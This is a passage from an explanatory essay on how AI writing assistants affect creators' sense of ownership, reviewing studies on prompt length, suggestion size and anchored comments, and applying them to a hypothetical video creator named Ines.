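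Participants enjoyed reviewing less than writing, but people in different roles felt they had contributed about equally. The researchers measured these experiences but didn't ask participants what they had hoped the story would achieve. The AI was unusually repetitive because every request used the same random seed. When the researchers reran the all-AI chains with more randomness, the stories became more varied, but still less so than the human ones.

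The results suggest that Ines should decide what the soup video is about before opening the advisor, then use it for the details. YouTube's Inspiration tab encourages the opposite order, which leaves the creator closer to the reviewer's role until filming begins. Planning first takes more thought at the start, and the experiment can't show how it would affect her watch time.

### Making the writer do more

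An advisor can also ask for more effort before it helps. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people wrote short stories alone or gave an AI prompts of different lengths. Those who wrote longer prompts felt more strongly that the story was theirs, and their comments suggest they had thought more about the plot. The researchers then got people to write longer prompts by making them hold down a button for longer when their prompt was short. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) also found that feelings of ownership grew with prompt length.

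Keeping the AI's contributions short may not protect a writer's sense of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people used an editor that offered small suggestions on request, which they could accept or ignore. Their sense of ownership fell by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale with general suggestions, and by 0.85 with suggestions from a coach persona. The work felt easier, but independent evaluators found the quality broadly similar, and slightly lower with the general suggestions.

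The size of a suggestion also seems to matter. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) describes earlier research in which suggesting the next paragraph improved quality, but longer completions left writers less satisfied because the writers felt less independent. An AI that comments on a draft leaves the writing to its author. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that attaching AI comments to specific passages improves writers' sense of agency and ownership.

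Creators can feel ownership of a text that doesn't achieve their goal. Ines could feel that every word of a recipe was hers even if nobody could follow it. Ownership might still affect the goal indirectly if people promote a text less when it doesn't feel like theirs, as may have happened on Change.org, but the ownership experiments didn't measure what people did with their stories afterwards.

A minimum prompt length also has a weakness, because people in a hurry can pad the prompt to reach it. Asking Ines what she wants viewers to do after the video would take less time than making her write forty words, and would give the advisor information that isn't in her retention data.
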